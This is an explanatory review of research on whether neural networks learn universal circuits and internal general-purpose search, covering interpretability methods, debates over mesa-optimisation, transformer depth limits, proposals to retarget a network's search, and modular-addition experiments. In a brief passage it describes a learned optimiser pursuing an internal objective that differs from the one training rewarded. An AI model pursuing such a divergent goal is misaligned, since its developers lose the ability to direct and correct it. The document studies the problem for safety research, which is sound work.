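# Do neural networks learn universal optimisation mechanisms, and can mechanistic interpretability find them?

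## What the question means: circuits, universality and internal optimisation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights and run a training procedure that adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs score well on some measure, such as how accurately the network predicts the next word of a text. Nobody wrote the resulting program, and it comes with no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what algorithm the network uses to turn an input into an output. Researchers study the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes on a given input.

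Two networks trained identically from different random starting weights end up with different final weights. Some researchers still expect them to learn the same internal algorithms. Some also expect one of those algorithms, at least in capable networks, to be a general procedure for searching among options and picking the best by some standard. If both expectations are right, researchers might be able to find that procedure in one network and recognise it in others.

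### How a transformer computes

Many of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind current AI assistants. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it.

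A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head scores the tokens it has access to (in a language model, that token and the ones before it), converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies over a weighted mix of information from those positions. Its feed-forward part, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, and writing *h* for the residual stream as it enters the layer, the computation is:

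*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

Every component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLPs contributed, and researchers can examine each contribution separately. Information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps a transformer can take to make a single prediction. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that if a subroutine has to run several times, the network must learn a separate copy for each place it uses it.

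### Features, circuits and the universality claim

The vocabulary of features and circuits comes largely from work on image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. Their paper, *Zoom In*, draws most of its examples from a network called InceptionV1 and makes three claims that they called speculative.

Olah and colleagues claim that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents a feature. InceptionV1, for example, contains curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. They come in families whose members together cover every orientation. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no obvious property in common.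 Olah and colleagues attribute such "polysemantic" neurons to superposition, in which a network spreads features across shared neurons so that it can represent more features than it has neurons.

They also claim that weights connect features into circuits, and that researchers can study these circuits rigorously. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. In one of their examples, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers and then feed neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. The standard example in language models is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers. One head supplies each position with information about the token before it. The other uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of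 the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the circuit promotes "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". The term "circuit" is now used more loosely. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow the nodes of a circuit to be whole attention heads or MLP layers as well as features.

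The remaining claim, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called their support for it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, and help to locate the edges of objects. The team had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. These few examples come from the early layers of vision models, where overlap would surprise few people. Olah and colleagues suggested that researchers could gather better evidence by characterising several features, showing that those same features (and not merely correlated ones) form in many models, and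 then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

Much of research strategy depends on how far universality holds. Olah and colleagues wrote that if it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in every new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which only some lessons carry over from one model to another.

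### Weak and strong universality

"Analogous" can cover very different degrees of resemblance. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that similarly trained networks converge on the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds that they share underlying principles and implement the same algorithm or family of algorithms, but that each network encodes it in a somewhat arbitrary way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists random seeds, training settings and architecture among the possible causes of this variation. The weak form has better support so far. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey reports attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, whereas the evidence for the strong form comes mostly from measures of representational similarity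 that recent studies have found to be fragile.

Even the strong form must be stated carefully, because nothing in a transformer singles out particular axes of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) therefore proposes that two networks have the same features if some rotation lines up their feature directions, even though the raw directions differ. This standard seems reasonable, since a difference that has no effect on the computation is a poor reason to say that two networks compute differently.

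Anyone claiming universality must also specify how the networks differ. The weakest claim covers networks that differ only in random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. Stronger claims cover networks that differ in size, architecture, training data or task. Evidence for a weak claim gives little support to the stronger ones.

Claims of universality can also differ in which property recurs across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five: what a component does, where in the network it sits, when in training it appears, how it connects to other components, and what region of weight space it occupies. Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a small language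 model. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more. *What, Where, and How* (2026) describes a similar split in two models of computer code. The same concepts had dedicated circuitry in both models, but the models processed them at different depths. Because the study compared only two models, it cannot separate the effects of architecture, data and the random start.

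### What counts as an optimiser

Most of the debate about search uses the definition of an optimiser from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". The training procedure meets this definition because it searches through possible weights for those that do well on the training measure. The network it produces may also meet the definition, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser. They use the term to describe the kind of algorithm the network runs, not a separate agent inside it.

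On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. The example in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything. A person did the optimising earlier, while looking for a design that would work. Most image classifiers are also products of optimisation that do no searching themselves. The distinction matters for safety because an optimiser's internal objective can differ from the one that training rewarded. Suppose engineers reward a program for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The program may learn the objective of reaching red things instead, and it will then navigate competently to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors.

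The definition's weak point is the word "search". NicholasKees and janus observe that people agree that textbook algorithms for exploring a game tree or a map count as search, but disagree about whether natural selection does. The agreed cases all generate candidates, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to narrow the field. A classifier also narrows a huge number of possible images down to one label, layer by layer, but that does not seem to be the kind of optimisation people worry about.

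### Five ways to choose a road

A small example shows how the possibilities differ. Suppose a network receives a map and has to output the first turning on the quickest route from the market to the station. The driver can reach the mill in two minutes and the station seven minutes later, or take four minutes to reach the bridge and three more to reach the station. The bridge route is quicker, at seven minutes instead of nine.

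The network might use a **heuristic**, a rule that maps a pattern in the input directly to an output, such as "the station is to the east, so turn east". If the bridge happens to lie east of the market, this rule gives the right answer, even though the network has computed nothing about either route. A network could contain thousands of such rules and perform very well.

It might use **iterative refinement**. Early layers give a rough answer, perhaps the mill because it is close, and later layers correct it. One lowers the mill's score because the road beyond it is long, and another raises the bridge's score. Transformers do seem to work this way much of the time. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes each layer as taking in a guess at the final output and reducing its error. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compared what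 each layer adds with the direction in which the prediction error grows, and found that at every layer the two pointed in opposing directions at least 95% of the time. This does not make the network an optimiser, because the researchers calculated the error from outside and the network need not represent it. But gradient descent, the usual training method, also improves a single candidate step by step, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as optimisation. Whether the network is an optimiser too depends on whether an objective represented inside it guides the corrections.

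With **look-ahead**, the network represents a future step and uses it to choose the present one. It has some internal record of "bridge, then station", and turns towards the bridge because of it. It need not have considered the mill. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) notes that it tested for look-ahead along a single line of play, and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

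**Search** requires comparing routes. The network works out that the route by the mill takes nine minutes and the route by the bridge takes seven, and selects the shorter one. It now has candidates and an objective, so it meets the definition of an optimiser. The candidates do not have to be complete routes. As NicholasKees and janus note, people often search over constraints instead. If a river crosses the map and every route needs a crossing, it makes sense to compare crossings. An investigator who looked only for complete routes in the activations would miss this kind of search.

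**General-purpose search** takes the goal as an input. A network that uses it to find a route to the station can also find one to the hospital, or the route with the fewest hills, without retraining. A network with the station fixed in its weights could still be searching, but giving it a new goal would require changing those weights. Generality comes in degrees, and a procedure that accepts any destination on one map is much less general than one that accepts most problems a person might pose. The theoretical case for expecting internal search mainly concerns highly general search.

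All five procedures give the same answer on this map. A crude heuristic will fail on some altered maps, so testing the network on them would help, but a large enough collection of heuristics can pass any fixed set of tests. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell the five procedures apart.

### Tools for looking inside

Ablation means removing part of a network, usually by replacing its activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs, to see how the output changes. If the route network turns towards the mill once a certain head is removed, it depended on that head for this map, but the experiment doesn't show what the head computed. Finding no change is even weaker evidence, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost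 effect. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) connects this self-repair with iterative refinement, because when several layers do overlapping work, later ones can compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

Activation patching is more selective than deleting an activation. Researchers replace the activation with the one that the network computed on a different input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers run a language model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", insert one saved activation, and measure how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any effect must come from that difference. Inserting activations from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. The two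 tests can give different results when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, because corrupting one of them then changes nothing. The results apply only to the kind of prompts that the researchers compared.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read specific information from the activations, such as the second junction on the driver's route. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. The probe may also be detecting something else. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for king safety in a chess network, which might be picking up the number of pieces on the board. A flexible probe can also compute the answer itself, so a good experiment includes a baseline. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the square on which a future move would land. It was right 92% of the time on the trained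 chess network and 15% of the time on a copy with random weights.

With a probe, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by learning a large dictionary of directions, *D*, and approximating each activation vector *h* as *Dz*, where *z* is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, which favours using only a few dictionary entries for each activation. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each entry and try to name it. In the route network, one entry might stand for "next to the station". These features are candidates, and showing that the network relies on one of them still requires an intervention such as ablation or patching.

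### Three questions

Discussions of this subject often conflate questions that can have different answers. The question of *recurrence* is whether separately trained networks contain the same mechanism, and if so, in what sense and across which differences in training. The question of *optimisation* is whether a given mechanism searches for what scores well on an internal objective or does something simpler that produces similar outputs. For example, curve detectors appear in many networks but don't optimise anything, while a single network might contain a search procedure that no other network shares.

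*Discoverability* is the question of whether circuit analysis can settle either question. Ablation, patching, probes and sparse autoencoders each fail to rule out some explanations, and more than one circuit may fit the same results. If that happens often, two research groups could describe the same network differently, or give matching descriptions of two networks that work in different ways.

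## Theoretical arguments about whether training produces a general optimiser

When Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training could produce mesa-optimisers, nobody had a clear example of one. They reasoned from the tasks that engineers set and the kinds of program that training tends to favour. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, later argued that the resulting search would also be general-purpose. The case rests on four premises, all of which critics have disputed: that varied tasks reward searching at run time, that training favours compact programs, that a search which accepts many goals is the most useful kind, and that a network has the capacity to run one.

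### Varied tasks

Hubinger and colleagues assume that doing well at a task takes some minimum amount of optimisation, which they measure in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do this optimisation in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can do it when it runs by searching for a good action in the situation it faces. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need any search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. The best chess and Go programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-written search procedure.

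A toy model shows why variety might tip the balance. Suppose there are *N* kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies *P* bits in all. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of its own optimisation uses up *f*(*x*) of them, and training has to spread the rest over all *N* situations. The optimisation that benefits any one situation is then:

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

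The model assumes that training finds the *x* that maximises this total. *x* is not divided by *N* because the network only has to deal with the situation it currently faces. For example, let *P* be 100 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². With two kinds of situation, the best *x* is 1, and tuning supplies 49.5 bits. With ten kinds, the best *x* is 5, and tuning supplies 7.5 bits. With twenty, the best *x* is 10, and the search uses the whole training budget.

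The argument's weak point is its assumption that the situations have nothing in common. If a heuristic tuned for one situation also works in others, training doesn't have to divide its effort *N* ways, and search loses much of its advantage. Hubinger and colleagues also expected training to favour heuristics over search in many systems at the time, since developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it.

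*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An agent could use such a model to predict the outcome of each plan in a search, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent compares plans.

### Compact programs

The other argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is about compression. Some tasks need a very complicated policy, and training tends to favour simple programs. A search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy, because it works out the details when it runs. For example, a network that has to output a path through one long maze could store every turn, but a program that solves any maze may be shorter than the list of turns. If the pressure towards short programs is strong enough, training on a single maze might produce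 a general maze-solver.

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the premise about simplicity. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function, which ignores running time. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order, which is too slow to be practical. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov's example allows 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Whatever the network uses of this for search is unavailable for a better direct policy. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks such as randomised mazes, which have so few regularities that a heuristic may have nothing to exploit.

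John Wentworth (2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that training favours programs that are simple in the sense of needing only a few of a network's parameters. The other parameters can then take almost any value, so many settings of the weights implement the same program, and training is more likely to land on one of them. Vendrov replied in the comments that if this were true, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but in practice they managed a factor of about two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq answered that the directions in which the weights can vary freely need not line up with individual parameters, so engineers couldn't remove them simply by deleting parameters.

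Vendrov thought that training favours a small weight norm, roughly the overall size of the weights, because engineers usually apply weight decay, a penalty that shrinks them. Bushnaq had unfinished mathematics suggesting that a small norm and a short description might be nearly the same thing. Vendrov said this would be a crux.

Recent proofs show that the link between small weights and simplicity depends on the architecture. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity *K* (the length of the shortest program that computes it), the smallest weight norm of a network that computes it, suitably scaled, approaches *K* / log₂ *K* as *K* grows. That supports Bushnaq. But Musat also describes a 2025 result by Jacot on residual networks without loops, where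 the smallest norm tracks circuit size, the number of elementary operations in the computation. A loop that evaluates a thousand positions can be written as a short program, but the equivalent circuit contains a thousand evaluations. In these networks, small weights therefore correspond to computations that need few operations, which is close to what Vendrov argued. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves speculated that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser.

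Both proofs concern the best possible network, which training may not find. Musat's preliminary work suggests that the full range of weights that fit the data does not favour short programs in the same way, which counts against the volume argument.

### Why a search might be general

Vendrov uses "search" to mean comparing candidates, which Wentworth thinks makes search look less efficient than it is. A person planning a trip to the grocery store checks their calendar first, because time is the tightest constraint, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than listing whole plans and scoring them. Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal and produces a plan, by whatever method.

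Efficient search needs heuristics, which are usually specialised. Wentworth argues that an efficient search can still be general if it produces its heuristics by a general method, problem relaxation. The searcher ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path from any square to the exit is a straight line. The length of that line is a rough estimate of the remaining distance, so the searcher can first explore squares where the estimate is low. A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, chooses which partial route to extend by adding an estimate of this kind to the distance already travelled.

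The straight-line rule works for any start and end point. Wentworth thinks heuristics are typically this general, because they mostly reflect constraints that many goals share. For example, someone with very little free time should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

Recursion is another reason to expect generality. Planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first require planning one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is a problem of the same type. A search procedure can call itself on this smaller problem if it takes its goal as an input, but not if Seattle is built into it. Even a network trained for one final goal might therefore benefit from a search procedure that can accept different goals.

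These arguments partly persuaded Vendrov, who wrote in the comments that general methods such as relaxation were a strong reason to expect something like A\* inside trained networks. Vendrov accepted the point about recursion only for recurrent networks, which feed their activations back through the same weights, and still thought the compression argument was wrong. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "search" means. People often solve problems by abstraction and consider only a few dozen options directly. Vendrov calls that "not very search-like", while Wentworth considers it the central example of search.

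### How much search fits in one pass

Vendrov's reservation about recursion comes from the fixed number of layers in an ordinary transformer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a 2023 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal on this limit. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a circuit of constant depth can reproduce a single pass through a transformer, however long the input is. The circuit can grow wider with the input and do more in parallel, but the number of dependent steps it can carry out in sequence stays fixed.

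In a small puzzle, for example, the player makes three moves with two options each, so there are two possible positions after the first move, four after the second and eight after the third. The network has to output the first move that leads to the best final position. A program that searches one step at a time generates 14 positions, scores the last eight and makes seven comparisons, for a total of 29 steps. A network can do this in seven steps by doing much of the work in parallel. It generates the positions level by level in three steps, scores all eight final positions in a fourth, and compares them in pairs in three more, which cuts the candidates from eight to four, then two, then one.

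The comparisons are easy to build. *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets* points out that a network can select the larger of two numbers with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The larger of *a* and *b* is *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*).

For a puzzle with *d* moves, the parallel method takes 2*d* + 1 steps and has to hold 2*ᵈ* final positions at once. If every step takes one layer, a 20-layer network can look nine moves ahead, provided it is wide enough to hold 512 final positions. Ten moves would take 21 layers, and extra width could not replace the missing layer. A good heuristic could reduce the width needed by discarding weak branches, but the network would still have to generate the levels in order. Each layer that generates positions would also need its own copy of the rules.

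A network can use a faster method when the input contains the whole tree and it only has to find which first branch leads to a marked leaf. Each node can begin with a pointer to its parent. If every node then copies its parent's pointer, it points two levels up, and further rounds of copying take it to four levels and then eight. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction whose range also grows exponentially with the number of layers. With *k* layers it can look 1 + 2*ᵏ*⁻³ steps ahead, which is nine steps for six layers and 129 for ten. Pointer-copying doesn't help with the puzzle above, because there the network has to compute each position before it can generate the next.

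Real models have more serial depth than the number of layers suggests, since each layer contains many operations in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper bounds on the longest chain of simple operations in Google's Gemma 3 models. At maximum input length, the bounds are 4,490 for the smallest model they analysed and 11,662 for the largest. They also note that, if widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, low-depth circuits cannot solve planning problems in general.

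A model may have enough layers to carry out a computation that training fails to find. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested models on graphs with several equal-length branches running out from a centre. The model had to name the first node on the branch that led to a target, without writing out any intermediate steps. A small eight-layer transformer learned to do this when the task needed three steps of planning but failed at four, and adding layers didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. Training language models directly on six, seven or eight steps never got them above chance, yet models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones. This shows that the models had the capacity for eight steps, but training on those problems alone hadn't found the method.

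Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and a partly built search procedure may not improve anything. Hubinger and colleagues call this issue reachability. A comment on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) roughly estimates that the time needed to learn a mechanism grows exponentially with the number of parts that must be in place before any of them are useful. For a mechanism with 1,000 parts, that number could be as high as 1,000, but it is at most 50 if training can assemble the mechanism from useful chunks of at most 50 parts. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics in full, but Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that fits the idea. Small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead when trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems, which let them build up the method gradually.

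The depth objection applies to a single pass through an ordinary transformer. A model that writes out its reasoning gets a new pass for each token, and *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a proof that *T* written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with *T* operations. The objection also applies less to recurrent networks, such as the one trained on the puzzle game Sokoban that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) presents as a real mesa-optimiser. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds that serial depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, but that designs which reason in their activations instead of in text could raise it a lot. If developers adopt those designs, the objection will be much weaker.

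### Retargeting the search

If networks do contain general-purpose search, it might be useful for safety. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes to "just retarget the search". The proposal assumes that an AI has a general-purpose search process and an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both and rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal. This would remove the risk that the network pursues a different objective from the one its developers chose, but they would still have to work out which objective to choose. Wentworth also didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

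The plan fails if there is no such search, if the search has no separable goal, or if researchers cannot find it. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the search exists or has a separable goal. He gave internal search a low prior probability because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he found the arguments for it fairly weak. He also argued that a model can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans with 10¹⁵ operations. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work would be generating good ones, and changing the criterion for choosing among them might not change how they are generated.

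Shah's more specific objection is that if a network always searches for the same thing, gradient descent would probably build in heuristics that work only for that goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. If you wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has instead, the search procedure would still run, but the heuristics that make it fast would be useless, as would its tables of solved endgames.

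Wentworth replied that relaxation can generate new heuristics and that recursion keeps the search general, because even a network with one final goal has many subgoals. Researchers would need to retarget only the "outermost call", which sets the overall goal, and the search could still choose its own subproblems. Shah accepted that a network could plausibly have this structure and that the efficiency objection didn't clearly apply to it, but still expected real systems to rely mostly on tuning to their training domains, with search in a minor role. Recursion explains why a network's search might stay general, but it doesn't show how much of the network's ability comes from that search.

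One attempt to retarget a small agent gave a result closer to what Shah expected. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) studied a transformer with about five million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Probes could predict which item the agent would gather next, but they did about as well on the raw game state as on the agent's activations, so they gave no evidence of a separate internal goal. Changing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as hunting cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to match the fine-tuned copy. However, these weights were specific to each goal, and the researcher concluded that the agent had partly retargetable reflexes and no long-range planning to redirect. The result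 is weak evidence about larger systems, since an agent this small may not have used search at all.

### Looking for the parts of a search

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus suggest working out which properties a learned search would need and testing for those, ideally in networks trained on mazes or chess. One possible property is a separate module that supplies the target. They warn that a test is often narrower than the hypothesis behind it. For example, if a linear probe finds no candidate plans, the network may still have them in a form that the probe can't read. A network might also compress the problem into its own concepts, or alternate between guessing a solution and using the guess to find constraints. They also recommend tools that record many things at once, so that researchers don't have to guess the right format in advance.

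The follow-up, *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), tries to define search in a way that covers every kind, and concludes that the definition is too broad to be useful. It proposes looking for smaller operations instead, and lists ten: generating options, eliminating them, evaluating, comparing, modifying, merging, splitting, rearranging, selecting, and reconsidering the input. Solving the three-move puzzle involves generating, evaluating, comparing and selecting. Researchers could look for one operation, use it to locate the next, and track how the operations combine during training.

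The post argues that finding even one of these operations would be strong evidence of search. That standard seems too low, because an image classifier also scores its possible labels and selects the highest-scoring one. Researchers would have to show that the operations work together, for example that lowering the score of one candidate plan makes the network switch to another. The post is also pessimistic about the whole project, since a search assembled from heuristics may have no consistent objective to find.

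### What each side expects researchers to find

If Wentworth is right, capable networks should contain machinery that they reuse for many goals and subgoals, with the current goal represented separately. Replacing that representation should make the network plan competently for the new goal, even if it never pursued that goal in training. Some of the network's heuristics should still apply after the change, because they describe the environment.

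Under Vendrov's original argument, most networks should learn a diffuse collection of heuristics, and search should appear mainly in domains like randomised mazes, where heuristics fail. Having conceded the point about relaxation, Vendrov would be less surprised by A\*-like procedures, though recursive ones should still be rare outside recurrent networks. If the depth argument is right, any search within a single pass of a transformer should be short or highly parallel.

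Shah's position allows for some search. If Shah is right, researchers might well see a network compare several plans, but most of its skill would lie in the heuristics that proposed them, and those heuristics would propose poor plans if the goal changed. Researchers therefore can't decide between Shah and Wentworth just by detecting candidate plans and their scores. They would also have to change the goal and measure how much of the network's competence remains.

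## Controlled experiments on modular addition and group operations

Small mathematical tasks give researchers their cleanest test of universality. The best-studied one is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3. A clock with 113 hours has only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can run a network on every pair. They also know the mathematics of the task thoroughly, which helps them recognise an algorithm in the weights. The networks are small enough that a team can train hundreds of them with different seeds and designs.

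Modular addition and group operations should be easy cases for universality, because tasks with so much structure may have few good solutions. If networks converge on the same solution, that would be only weak evidence about larger networks, including how pretrained language models do arithmetic, but a failure to converge even on these tasks would be a bad sign for universality.

### Adding numbers as angles

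Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, as on a 113-hour clock. The model soon memorised its training examples, which were 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, but took about 10,000 passes through them to start getting the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

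The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights treats numbers as angles:

1. The embedding turns the number *a* into the point (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)) on a circle, and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles. They use the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
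3. The output weights give each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct.
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210°, or the point (−0.866, −0.5), and 8 becomes 240°, or (−0.5, −0.866). The identities give a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is the point for 3, at 90°. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

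The correct answer scores only 0.134 higher than the next-highest answers, and on a 113-hour clock the margin would be about 0.0015. Adding scores from other frequencies widens the margin, because those frequencies put neighbouring numbers far apart. With *k* = 5 on the 12-hour clock, the answer 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 drop to −0.866. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 3 a total of 2, while the next-highest answers, 1 and 5, get 1. The network trained on the 113-hour clock used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

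The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum reduced the error on unseen pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circuit during training. It grew gradually while the network still seemed to be only memorising, and the sudden improvement came later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues describe a follow-up explanation in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. This pressure is one reason to expect separate networks to converge.

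The network scores every possible answer and selects the highest, as an image classifier does, but this isn't enough to make it an optimiser. It has already computed the sum as an angle before it scores the answers, and the last step only converts that angle back into a number. These experiments therefore provide evidence about whether mechanisms recur and whether researchers can identify them, but not about whether networks learn to search.

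### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock algorithm and found that similar networks often use a different one. The Clock algorithm must multiply values from one input by values from the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies what it copies by weights that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with attention fixed to give every position the same weight, so attention could only add the two vectors.

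This network learned what they call the Pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points to get their midpoint. For 7 and 8 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7.5. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it lies in the direction of 1.5, directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. To give the same answer for both slices, the network needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

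The resulting score is:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The second is the Clock score. For 7 and 8, the first factor is cos(15°), or 0.966, so the algorithm works almost as well as the Clock. For 1 and 7, it is cos(90°), or 0, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. Every answer then scores zero, and the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, which has the same midpoint.

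Other frequencies can help because they arrange the numbers differently. If you double the frequency on the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 land on the same point and the factor rises to 1. However, the possible answers 2 and 8 also land on the same point, so they tie. No choice of frequencies fully solves this on a 12-hour clock, because the odd ones give a factor of zero for opposite numbers and the even ones can't distinguish answers that are six hours apart.

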